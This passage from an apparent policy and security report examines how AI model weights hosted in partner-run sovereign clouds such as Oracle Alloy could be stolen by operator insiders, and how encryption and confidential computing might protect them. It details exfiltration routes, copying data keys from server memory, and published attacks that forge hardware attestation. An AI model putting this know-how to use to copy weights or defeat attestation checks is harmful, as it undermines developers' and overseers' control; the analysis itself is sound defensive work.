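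The rule also weakens the protection that weights get from their size. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer over an otherwise empty 10-gigabit circuit. The operator could monitor the volume of traffic, and a sudden terabyte going to Oracle's management addresses should look unusual. The operator could then call Oracle or unplug the cable. But Oracle's rules would prevent it from setting its firewall to stop such a transfer automatically, so it might notice the theft only after the weights had gone.

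Oracle decides which addresses count as its own. It gives the operator an allowlist of connections that the firewall must admit, and the operator has 72 hours to apply any change that Oracle announces. A new entry allows outside machines to try to connect, but it doesn't open a stored file or a server's memory. The operator has enough time to ask Oracle about an unfamiliar address, but the architecture document gives it no right to refuse the change. Most changes are presumably routine. The danger would come from an intruder who had taken over Oracle's management systems, or from an order to Oracle that the operator didn't know about. In both cases, the operator would be following the rules by letting the traffic through.

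The fourth part of the path is the out-of-band link, a separate one-gigabit Internet connection for emergencies. It leads to a hardened server from which engineers can open a terminal on the region's edge routers, the devices that connect it to the outside world. Someone with this access could repair a broken connection or cut the region off, in which case the ministry's staff might lose access to their model until the routers worked again. Nothing in Oracle's description suggests that the link reaches storage or GPU servers, so it would be a poor way to steal a model. Oracle could still reach the routers if the operator closed only the main link, so an operator that wanted to shut Oracle out would have to disconnect both.

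Cutting the circuits would be a drastic step, because Oracle requires them to stay active for the region to work. The weights and servers would still be in the building, and a model that was already running might keep answering questions for some time. But Oracle's engineers could no longer repair the platform or send updates. Whether an update could itself provide a way into the region is a separate problem.

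Oracle's architecture document covers both Dedicated Region and Alloy, and some sentences in it may fit Dedicated Region better. The general remark that Oracle operates the region is probably one of them. The firewall rule is less likely to be, because it mentions Alloy by name.

### Oracle's reply, and the products it covers

Oracle has reasonable protections against its engineers moving freely through a customer's cloud, but it documents most of them for products other than Alloy, which is a problem for Alloy customers. It limits how long engineers have access and records what they do. It says that customers can hold their own encryption keys, and it sells some products for isolated sites.

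Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security* explains that the company's engineers connect to a Dedicated Region from company-managed devices, identify themselves with a hardware security key, and go through a bastion, a guarded server that controls entry to the others. Their access expires and covers only the machines the task requires. These limits are sensible, but the customer has to trust Oracle to set and enforce them on its own staff.

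After the handover to the customer, Oracle's engineers can still reach the underlying machines they maintain, because they connect through the bastion rather than the console, a website for managing accounts and services. A buyer could easily misread Oracle's *Dedicated Region*, a guide to identity and access, as saying otherwise, because it says that Oracle "no longer has console access" after the handover and that the customer can delete any accounts Oracle employees still have. The customer's staff get six predefined roles. One is for an administrator who manages users, and the other five mostly cover billing, orders, subscriptions, spending limits and capacity. None of the six is described as a login to the physical servers.

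Dedicated Region customers report security problems to Oracle too. If they notice a suspicious user, they file a ticket at the highest severity, and Oracle's security support team handles it and decides its status. This is convenient when the suspect is an outsider, but it also means that a complaint about an Oracle engineer goes to the engineer's employer.

Oracle's strongest protection is a tool that requires its engineers to get the customer's approval before they access the customer's infrastructure. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) confusingly uses "operator" to mean an Oracle employee. The tool removes the engineers' standing accounts, so an engineer must send a request stating the time and privileges required. Once the customer approves, the tool creates a temporary account, opens a temporary network connection, and records every command and keystroke, usually within 30 seconds.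 The customer can end the session at any time, which closes the connection and deletes the account.

There are five levels of privilege, and Oracle openly acknowledges the risks of the top two. At the second-highest level, an engineer controls virtual machines and can shut them down or reach the files on their disks, which Oracle calls a significant risk to data. Oracle says database encryption still protects the customer's records at this level, but a model's weights are ordinary files and wouldn't normally be in the database. At the highest level, an engineer has unlimited rights on every machine except the customer's own virtual machines, and could stop audit logs from leaving the system. On some installations, a second log at the bastion partly compensates for this. The tool covers only people who log in, not automated tools.

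Customers also have a reason to approve access requests without reviewing each one. Oracle wants an answer within 15 minutes, and if a slower reply causes an interruption, Oracle may leave it out of the availability figures it is judged on. Customers who can't answer that fast can approve requests in advance. A ministry with a small night shift would be tempted to do this, but the approval step would then only record who had access. Oracle's support for commercial clouds follows the working day around the world, so the engineer may be in another country and may not be in an Oracle office.

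Operator Access Control covers several of Oracle's database services, along with Compute Cloud@Customer, a smaller system that Oracle installs at a customer's site. Alloy isn't on the list. If Oracle extended the tool to Alloy, somebody would have to decide who approves access requests. The operator would be the obvious choice, although the ministry has more to lose if service is interrupted, as does the developer if someone copies the weights.

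The index of Oracle's documentation for dedicated clouds lists an overview of Alloy beside the architecture and building guides. Dedicated Region has public guides to security and identity, but Alloy apparently has none of its own. Oracle may well give customers Alloy's access rules before they sign, as it does with a detailed document on building requirements and obligations. But a developer deciding whether to let its weights into an Alloy cloud isn't a party to the contract between Oracle and the operator, and would have to ask one of them for it.

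Techzine, an IT news site, interviewed Oracle vice president Michiel van Vlimmeren and reported that on Alloy, the local provider or even the end customer may control the encryption. Van Vlimmeren argued that such measures contradict "the presumption of American intervention". His argument is reasonable for stored weights if the key is kept outside the cloud's own key service, but customer-held keys alone don't protect a running model.

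Isolating the site would close the management path, because Oracle's engineers would have no connection to it. Oracle's product index includes Compute Cloud@Customer Isolated, whose name suggests a version for sites without an outside connection. Oracle's published architecture for Alloy requires an Internet connection, so an Alloy customer can't assume that isolation is available. A buyer that wants both isolation and a local operator would need to ask Oracle whether it will sell them together.

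On this evidence, the critics are closer to the truth about Alloy than about S3NS. Oracle keeps a permanent route into the region and does the repairs that need the deepest access, and the operator can't filter Oracle's traffic. The critics would be wrong to say that the operator has no control, because it can cut the power or suspend an account. A model developer that already trusts Oracle with its weights elsewhere may even prefer Alloy, if the particular contract gives the operator fewer administrator logins.

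### The operators, in Japan and the Gulf

Oracle's product page names two Alloy operators. NRI "delivers" sovereign cloud services in Japan, so its Alloy cloud appears to be operating. NRI had already run financial applications on Dedicated Region before it started. Saudi Telecom Company (stc), one of the largest IT and telecom providers in the Middle East, "will make" such services available in Saudi Arabia. That wording describes a plan, so a developer would need to check that stc's Alloy cloud has opened before relying on it to host a model.

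The United Arab Emirates seems to be further along. In July 2025, Oracle (2025) announced that du, an Emirati telecom company, would use Alloy to run a "National Hypercloud" for the public sector from its own data centre. The announcement is partly in the future tense (du "will run" the Hypercloud) and partly in the present (its customers "now have access" to more than 200 Oracle services). In Oracle's brochure, du's head of IT services, Jasim Al Awadi, says the company provides the cloud to public and private customers, who can use generative AI on it. All of this comes from Oracle or its partner, so it is better evidence that du is selling the service than that ministries have moved important systems to it.

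Oracle says the Hypercloud will help manage "strategic public sector data" and give du's customers greater control over operations, location and security, which is more modest than the full control it promised partners in 2022. Location is the easiest to confirm, because the data centre is du's. Control over operations depends on how much of the technical work du has taken on. If du's cloud follows the published architecture, Oracle's management traffic crosses the border into du's data centre and du has to let it through. An Emirati ministry that fine-tunes a model on government files would want to know which Oracle engineers can log in and from where, and a foreign developer that licensed the original model would want to know the same about du's engineers.

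A ministry that doesn't want its model in a shared data centre may be able to keep the machines in its own. Oracle has announced that partners can order Alloy Reserved Regions, each of which serves a single customer, can be in that customer's building, and isn't visible to other customers. According to Oracle, the Alloy partner manages a Reserved Region under the same governance model as its main regions. The ministry would control physical access and power, and no other customer's programs would run on the same hardware. The operator's staff, and presumably Oracle's engineers, would have the same role as before. If the ministry used one of the operator's main regions as a backup, a second copy of the weights would be in the shared data centre.

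## The view that each added operator adds people who could take the weights

Critics of Oracle Alloy worry that Oracle's engineers can still get into a cloud that a local company is supposed to run. An American developer with an unreleased model may find that access reassuring, since it may already keep weights on Oracle's machines elsewhere. It knows much less about the local company's administrators. From the developer's point of view, each added company brings more employees who could be bribed and more passwords that could be stolen.

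Sovereign clouds grew out of customers' wish to keep their data away from the foreign provider. Model weights raise a different concern, because they usually belong to a foreign developer, which needs protection from whoever runs the machines locally. Mohammed Retmi is responsible for sovereign clouds at Core42, a unit of the Emirati AI company G42. In Khaleej Times' *UAE government AI drive raises focus on sovereign cloud security* (2026), he describes sovereignty as "the ability to set your own risk tolerance for data and AI". That is sensible for a customer's own files, but a customer that hosts somebody else's model is also setting the developer's risk tolerance.

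### One crash, two files

Suppose an Emirati ministry keeps a database of benefit claims in a partner-run cloud, along with an American developer's model that reads the claims and drafts replies. The operator protects the ministry by barring the technology owner's staff from logging in and requiring its own approval before anything leaves the region.

One night the GPU server crashes. A local administrator logs in, saves a copy of its memory and moves the copy to a test machine to look for the fault. The copy contains that night's claims and the model's weights, both in readable form.

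The rule has worked as far as the claims are concerned, because the copy is still in the country, its holder is subject to local law, and no foreign engineer has seen it.

If an employee of the operator, whom the developer never vetted, copies the full weights to a second machine, the technology owner's engineers can't check what happens to the copy. The developer's monitoring software may try to send a warning, but the operator's checkpoint holds outgoing traffic until somebody approves it. Any logs the developer requests will come from the operator, whose employee made the copy.

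Nobody in this example has broken the rule. Precautions such as requiring two people for every login of this kind and deleting the copy afterwards would help both owners, but they would still disagree about who should employ the second person. The developer would like someone from outside the operator, and the ministry doesn't want a foreigner looking at its claims.

The reversal doesn't apply to every model owner. A developer that competes with Google's Gemini models also has reason to keep Google's engineers away from its weights, so it might welcome the same rule the ministry does.

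### RAND's levels and the number of people

Most of the vocabulary for the developer's side comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed about 30 security and AI specialists and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of RAND's limits on access |
|---|---|---|
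| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Relevant employees only, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 100 people through tools that limit output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies; no third-party service |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | No third parties at all |
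| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody interacts with the system alone |

The limits on how many people can access the weights start at SL3 because RAND begins to defend against insiders at that level. One insider is enough to steal the weights. RAND explains that a recruiter doesn't have to say who they work for and can invent a cause that suits the target. For example, a recruiter might tell an administrator who thinks his country should have its own AI that a copy of the weights is for a national laboratory. Recruiters can also use threats, and a state can put people in jail.

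RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. In a partner-run cloud, the colleagues who might notice such behaviour work for the operator, so the developer finds out only if the operator tells it.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let people work with the weights only through narrow interfaces that make copying hard. At SL4, hardware would also cap the total data leaving the protected machines each year at, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, which one of Alloy's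 10-gigabit circuits could carry in 40 seconds. The cap would therefore have to be on the servers running the model, and the operator would have to agree to install it.

File size also protects the weights less than it appears to. RAND warns that a thief who copied only four bits of each weight might still get a model that performs well. It recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the whole file.

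RAND's ban on third-party services, read literally, excludes partner-run clouds from SL3 upwards. RAND probably means that an outside company may house the weights but must not be able to read them. It allows SL3 weights on a cloud provider's machines if the network is for sensitive data and no other organization shares the hardware. It also lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organization runs the model, among the environments that need protection. An operator that controls the hypervisor on an ordinary server can read the weights.

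RAND doubts that a standard cloud service would be enough for SL4, although "a more boutique service" might be. It wants at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. An account in S3NS's shared region wouldn't meet that condition, but a region built for one customer might, if the operator accepted the other SL4 rules.

RAND mostly assumes, when it analyses attacks by states, that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights secretly. It says organizations will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A developer that hosts its model in such a country has this problem even if its headquarters are somewhere safer.

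### What has been added since 2024

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct extension of RAND's top level. It is a draft by a non-profit task force whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that run only approved code, have a physical limit on outgoing data, and are inside a network with no outside connections. Staff are vetted at one of five levels. Only those at the top level may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs.

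Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can adequately vet the people who could take model weights, or whether governments would have to help. If a developer can't adequately vet its own employees, it will have more trouble with those of a telecom company in another country. The host government could vet them, but it would check their loyalty to its own state, which may be one of the parties the developer is worried about.

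The draft has limited relevance to the ministry's model. It is mainly about a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, and the closed network it describes is for development and internal use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) deals more directly with models that leave the laboratory. It proposes hardware-enforced protection that could allow deployment in national security settings where confidential computing is insufficient. RAND had suggested a similar sealed device that runs a model but can't output its weights, and knew of no working example. The 2026 agenda still describes the benefits as hypothetical.

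Developers' public promises are less specific than either proposal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to follow RAND's recommendations once its models show certain dangerous abilities. The developer would use "strong access controls" to limit who can reach its training environments, code and parameters. The reviewers gave the framework zero for quantitative security thresholds. The quoted promise doesn't limit how many people can have access or set rules for companies that host the model, so a developer with this policy would have to write both into each hosting contract.

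Developers may not meet RAND's standard on their own premises either. In a talk published by FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A developer that rejects a local operator for falling short of SL3 may be applying a standard it does not yet meet itself.

No one certifies RAND's levels either, and RAND says they are not a compliance regime. Another RAND report, on how industries such as nuclear power enforce security standards, lists verification and enforcement among the foundations of a working system. SecNumCloud's audits don't make up for the lack of certification, because the qualification isn't meant to protect data from the operator.

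### American warnings about the Gulf

American officials and researchers have said more about Gulf countries and companies than about the administrators those companies employ. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) comes closest to discussing the administrators. It names insiders and foreign intelligence services as threats to weights held abroad, and says the severity of the risks depends partly on whether an American or a foreign cloud company operates the site, but it doesn't estimate how large the difference is. The paper is the first from a project that Google.org, Google's charitable arm, helps fund, and Google would gain if governments preferred American operators.

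In late 2024, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND made a broader claim to Transformer, an AI news site, saying he expected weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if companies built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the site he thought it would be "a lot easier" for China to steal models trained there, partly because American agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft overseas. Pilz's reason would also apply to an American-run data centre in the Gulf, so it isn't an argument against local operators in particular.

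Staff at the US Commerce Department made a more specific accusation in 2025, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a *Politico* report. They warned that G42 relied on unprotected systems that third parties could reach, and that it used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Senior officials, including Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, disregarded the warnings. This evidence is second-hand, and the summary names the wrong person as head of Core42. The Huawei claim also fits poorly with NDTV Profit's *AI Cold War*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, which says that G42 removed Huawei equipment after American officials raised concerns. Both reports could be accurate if the removal was incomplete or the staff relied on old information.

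Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defends the company's controls in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). He calls Core42's "regulated technology environment" the gold standard and says the American government and Microsoft heavily influenced its design. It covers both the physical diversion of chips and access to the systems. These are the right things to control, but Al Kaissi is describing his own company's work, and chips are easier to count than copies of model weights.

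The US government also has some influence over who runs these sites. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) raises the possibility that G42 could put its most sensitive operations under American control to keep its access to chips. A developer might like having Americans in control, but an Emirati ministry would dislike it.

### Insiders at home, and witnesses abroad

Defenders of local operators can fairly point out that some insiders always have access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that building a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to its weights, and that a dedicated team continuously supervises them. A region that Google or Oracle runs itself also has insiders, namely the provider's administrators. In PREMI3NS, if the barrier works, S3NS's staff replace Google's, and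 the number of people with access may fall, because S3NS has fewer than 200 employees. The developer's concern applies more to Alloy, where the operator's administrators may come on top of Oracle's. The public record offers little help in calculating how much the total risk changes. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, while RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly.

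A local operator may also be stricter than the provider it replaces. ANSSI examines S3NS's administrators and their workstations, and Thales is used to protecting military secrets. A developer could reasonably prefer a small team under such scrutiny to a much larger one abroad. The developer would still want to see the vetting rules, because an operator can be much less strict about its own engineers than about foreign ones.

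The most persuasive reply is that a second company can catch the first one misusing its access. S3NS might do this by checking Google's updates, and an Alloy operator might do it by watching processor use. But the developer also needs somebody to watch the operator, and keeping the technology owner out removes the most obvious candidate. On Alloy, Oracle still monitors the platform and might notice unusual activity.

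An extra company protects the weights most when neither company can reach them alone. RAND and Thiergart et al. both call for two people to approve the most sensitive actions, and a contract could require those people to have different employers. S3NS couldn't easily use Google as the second approver, because ANSSI's case for the service depends on Google having no part in daily operations. The developer could instead provide an approver who can refuse logins but can't log in.

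## The view that encryption, not the choice of operator, should protect the weights

A computer can do the job of an approver who can refuse a login but can't log in. A developer can keep the key that decrypts its weights on its own computers, and set those computers to release the key only to a server that meets its conditions. People who favour this approach think that if the weights are readable only inside hardware that the cloud's staff can't open, it matters much less whether those staff work for Google, Thales or a telecom company in the Gulf.

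Anthropic has done the most to publicize this view. In the summary of a conference talk, its deputy chief information security officer called confidential computing "the control that protects the control" (Clinton, 2026). He expects AI models to catch security bugs before software ships, and thinks this advantage would reverse overnight if somebody stole the weights of such a model. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay, adds that the same hardware can protect users' questions, so a thief would have to break the same protections to get either the weights or the questions. In the earlier example of the crashed server, the ministry and the developer would have less reason to disagree about who should watch the administrator if the administrator's copy of the memory were unreadable.

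### Two keys for one file

Encryption protects stored weights well if the right party has the key. The usual method is envelope encryption. The developer's computer makes a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and encrypts the weights with it. The developer's key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.

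When the model starts, the server in the cloud sends the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the request, decrypts the data key and sends it back. The server then uses it to decrypt the weights. Because the key service handles only 32 bytes, however large the model is, it can easily be in another country. To replace the second key, the developer has to re-encrypt only the data key, not a terabyte of weights.

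Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud's own key system is the most convenient, but an intruder with an administrator's account can edit its permissions. Running the service on the developer's own machines removes that risk, but the developer then has to build it securely, protect its connection over an outside network and correctly verify which machines are requesting keys. The service can also run inside the protected hardware, beside the model, so that the key never leaves that hardware. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this third arrangement, though it is awkward on some current systems because the isolated machine has no permanent storage.

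When a sovereign cloud offers external key management, the customer or a local company usually holds the key, as S3NS does in CRYPT3NS. A developer that wants to protect its weights has to hold the key itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that any other party in charge of the key service could decrypt the weights if it obtained the encrypted file and was restricted only by software rules. A ministry could therefore buy a cloud with excellent external key management that gives the developer no protection.

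Even a key service run by a trusted party can't protect the weights while the model is running, because the server's memory then contains them in unencrypted form. The memory also contains the data key, which is much easier to steal. The operator already has the encrypted one-terabyte file on its own disks, so an administrator who copies the 32-byte key from memory can decrypt the file later on another machine. Because only the key would leave the GPU server, an alarm for large transfers would detect nothing until somebody tried to take the decrypted file out of the building.

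### What withdrawing a key undoes

If the developer learns that one of the operator's employees has been copying files and immediately blocks the key, the running model will keep working, because its server already has everything it needs in memory. It might run for weeks. The block takes effect when the server restarts or the operator tries to start another copy, because the key service will not release the key.

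The block also makes the encrypted files in storage unreadable, including backups that the developer has forgotten about. This helps because a developer can hardly check that somebody else's cloud has deleted every backup. But it doesn't affect any readable copy the employee has already made, and if the employee took the data key, that key can still decrypt the stored files. The developer could encrypt the weights again with a new data key, but it would have to trust the operator to delete the old files.

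A developer could shorten the delay by writing its serving program to request permission every hour and erase the weights if it gets no reply. But on an ordinary server, an administrator could alter that program, or freeze the machine and read its memory. The ministry may also object, because a network fault between two countries would stop its model within the hour. Even without hourly checks, the model can't restart if the developer's key service is down or the developer has decided to drop the ministry as a customer.

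### A machine that proves what it is running

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights after the key service has released the key. It also provides a better basis for releasing the key. An administrator can steal a password or edit a permission, so the key service requires evidence about the machine itself.

The sequence below follows the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Some details of current hardware come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study from the company Confidential.ai.

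1. The operator starts an isolated virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its current version SEV-SNP. The program inside loads and runs models but contains no secrets, so the operator may read it.
2. The hardware measures the software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
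3. The hardware signs the measurement with a key whose authenticity the chip maker vouches for. This signed statement is the attestation. It includes a new public key, and only the isolated machine has the matching private key. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The isolated machine sends the attestation to the model owner's key service over the operator's network.
5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. It should also refuse a machine in debug mode, which would let an outsider watch the program run.
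6. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the new public key and sends it back. The operator can intercept this message but can't read it.
7. The isolated machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

If the server crashes after that, the local administrator can still copy the isolated machine's memory but gets only ciphertext. The administrator will also have more trouble finding the fault. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's tools for tracing GPU activity are disabled in confidential mode, and that one of its timing functions can return negative numbers. Both restrictions are deliberate, because detailed traces and timings can leak secrets.

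Attestation also makes it harder to use or alter the model without permission. An administrator who wants to start a second copy has to get the key from the key service, which can count the copies and refuse. The service also refuses if the administrator has removed a filter from the program, because the measurement changes, but this works only if the filter is part of the measured software. Attestation does not prevent the operator from switching the model off.

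### What a developer can use today

Confidential computing used to exclude GPUs, where a model does nearly all its work. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs. Several H100s running one model therefore have to communicate through the host computer, which is slower. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is supposed to encrypt both the memory and the links. PREMI3NS offers H100s, so a developer with a large model would still face that chip's limits there after S3NS adds confidential computing.

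Researchers disagree about how well Blackwell closes this gap. Asad and Grunseid write that weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, but they did not test security, and the overhead they measured comes from the links and the command channel. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that confidential computing protects data moving between chips but does little to stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from GPU memory. It proposes splitting the weights into pieces and shuffling their positions in memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, says Nvidia discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether the design meets its goals. A developer would probably need to get the details from Nvidia under a confidentiality agreement to settle the question for Blackwell.

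Speed is no longer a good reason to refuse encryption. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off. For serving a 229-billion-parameter model, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5 percent on four Blackwell GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. Losses of 30 to 40 percent came from poorly configured software or from workloads with long prompts and short answers. Training throughput fell by 10 to 13 percent because the GPUs exchange far more data. Confidential.ai has an interest in low figures, but the comparison is fair and the paper includes the unfavourable results.

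Google sells most of the necessary parts in its own cloud. Its Confidential Space lets several parties work on data without showing it to each other or to Google. In *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI*, Lugani and Haridas (2025) listed sharing proprietary models as one use and promised a preview with H100 GPUs. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced that the H100 version was generally available and that Intel's attestation service could check a machine before the customer's keys are released, so the customer no longer has to rely on Google's word. If the machine has an Intel processor, the company checking it would also be the processor's manufacturer.

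Google's term "workload operator" can mislead a reader who has partner-run clouds in mind. It means the person who launches the customer's program, not the company that runs the data centre. Lugani and Narjala write that Confidential Space removes the workload operator from the trust boundary, the set of parties a user has to trust. Google also claims protection against the cloud provider, but that is a separate claim and harder to prove.

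The version of AMD's technology also matters. Google's confidential machines with Blackwell GPUs were in preview in June 2026, and the announcement says they use AMD SEV. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the original SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory but did not stop a malicious hypervisor from rearranging it or restoring old contents. AMD added SEV-SNP to prevent that. Google names SEV-SNP for some of its other machines, so a developer should ask which version it would get.

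Apple provides the best evidence that a demanding company will trust this technology on somebody else's machines. According to Lugani and Narjala, part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's users, now runs on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX and Blackwell GPUs. But this arrangement protects users' data, and the choice of operator still mattered to Apple, which also uses Google's security chip and helped build the host software. Kumar, in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, credits Blackwell with letting customers run Google's Gemini in their own data centres, but mentions only that it protects prompts and fine-tuning data.

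Anthropic's published design for its own models was less complete than the sequence above. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains that not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so the company was working on a small trusted loader that runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only software that handles decrypted weights. The rest of the serving software, which changes often, sends requests to the loader. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build system has then signed. A key server checks the loader's attestation before releasing the decryption key.

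This design reduces the amount of software that could leak the weights. It still depends on the operator, because the hypervisor, rather than encrypted memory, separates the loader from everything else. Anthropic acknowledged that it would rely on its compute providers to secure both the hypervisor and the data centre while it worked on closing this gap. That may be acceptable with Amazon or Google, whose machines it already uses. In a partner-run cloud, the same design would require the developer to rely on the operator's administrators, which it was trying to avoid.

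A ministry that fine-tunes the model needs to protect the weights outside the serving stage too. *AI Security Priorities* calls for equivalent safeguards during fine-tuning, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the whole system. If the ministry's engineers adapt the model on an ordinary server, the operator can read the weights there without attacking the protected one.

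### Who still has to be trusted

With complete confidential computing, neither the technology owner's hypervisor nor the operator's administrators can read the isolated machine's memory, so both parties lose most of their power to copy weights. The model owner has to trust other people and components instead.

| What must work | Who is responsible | What a failure could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation in the processor and GPU | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | Someone reads the weights while the model runs |
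| Signing keys in the chips | The chip makers | An unprotected machine passes as a protected one |
| Firmware, the built-in software of the chips | The chip makers write it and the operator usually installs it | Either of the failures above |
| The measured program | Its authors and whoever builds it | An approved program leaks the weights |
| The key service | The model owner, if it runs the service itself | The wrong machine receives the key |
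| Physical security | The operator, sometimes with the technology owner | Someone tampers with the hardware |

Attestation identifies a program but can't show whether it contains hidden malicious code. If whoever builds the loader hides a leak in it, the hardware will measure and sign that version as usual. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code, and they recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file. The developer, the ministry and the operator could each build the loader and compare the results. The loader should also contain as little outside software as possible, because any flaw in that software would be present inside the protected machine.

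The developer also has to promptly remove unsafe versions of its loader from the key service's list of approved programs, even if this stops the ministry's model until the operator installs a fixed version. If the developer finds a serious bug in version 4 and releases version 5 but leaves version 4 on the list, an administrator who knows about the bug can start the old version, pass attestation without faking anything, and then use the bug to get at the weights.

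An American developer may be happy to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of a local telecom company. A European ministry that chose a partner-run cloud to depend less on American companies sees this change differently. Encryption protects its questions, but the ministry still depends on American chips and now also on an encryption-key service that the developer controls.

### Attacks on the memory encryption

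In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the encryption that confidential computing relies on. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same location always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. A fourth attack, published in 2026, does not require an interposer.

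| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory | An interposer | Attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | An interposer that costs less than €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Equipment that costs less than $1,000, and control of the operating system | Attestation keys on Intel; a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD |
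| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software and firmware | The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys |

These attacks threaten model weights mainly through attestation, and none of them reads weights directly from a GPU. In The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the WireTap researchers say that a thief with these keys can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". SGX is an older Intel feature that isolates one program instead of a whole virtual machine, so a developer would be more likely to use TDX for a large model. But in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) found that both features depend on the same Intel-signed component for attestation. They extracted its key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign false TDX reports as well.

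They also defeated Nvidia's check. Using the forged Intel reports, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and ran a language model's user interface with no hardware protection. With the ministry's model, such a forgery would lead the key service to approve an unprotected machine and send it the data key, while the developer's log would record a normal restart.

The equipment is cheap enough for almost anyone. Earlier research put the cost of this kind of interposer at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says someone with physical access can carry it out without leaving a trace.

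Intel replied that it had never promised its processors would stop such attacks. It said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data. It therefore did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position on the DDR5 attack. SC Media, a security news site, reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail.

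Intel's position is consistent with its earlier documents, and a chip can hardly be secured against every owner who physically tampers with it. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update can't change the encryption in current processors, so buyers can't patch the problem. The researchers expect attacks of this type to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The history of AMD's fixes also suggests caution. According to SecurityWeek, an attack called BadRAM broke AMD's protections in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and the same research team then developed another attack, Battering RAM.

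BadFuse undermines the usual defence that an attacker needs physical access to the hardware. Shen and Qin tested an EPYC 7413, from AMD's Milan generation, and took control of the chip's security processor using only software. They obtained a secret that lets its holder forge attestation for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw they had used. AMD had designed its attestation keys to prevent this by giving each firmware version a key that older versions can't calculate. AMD nonetheless told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack starts with a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

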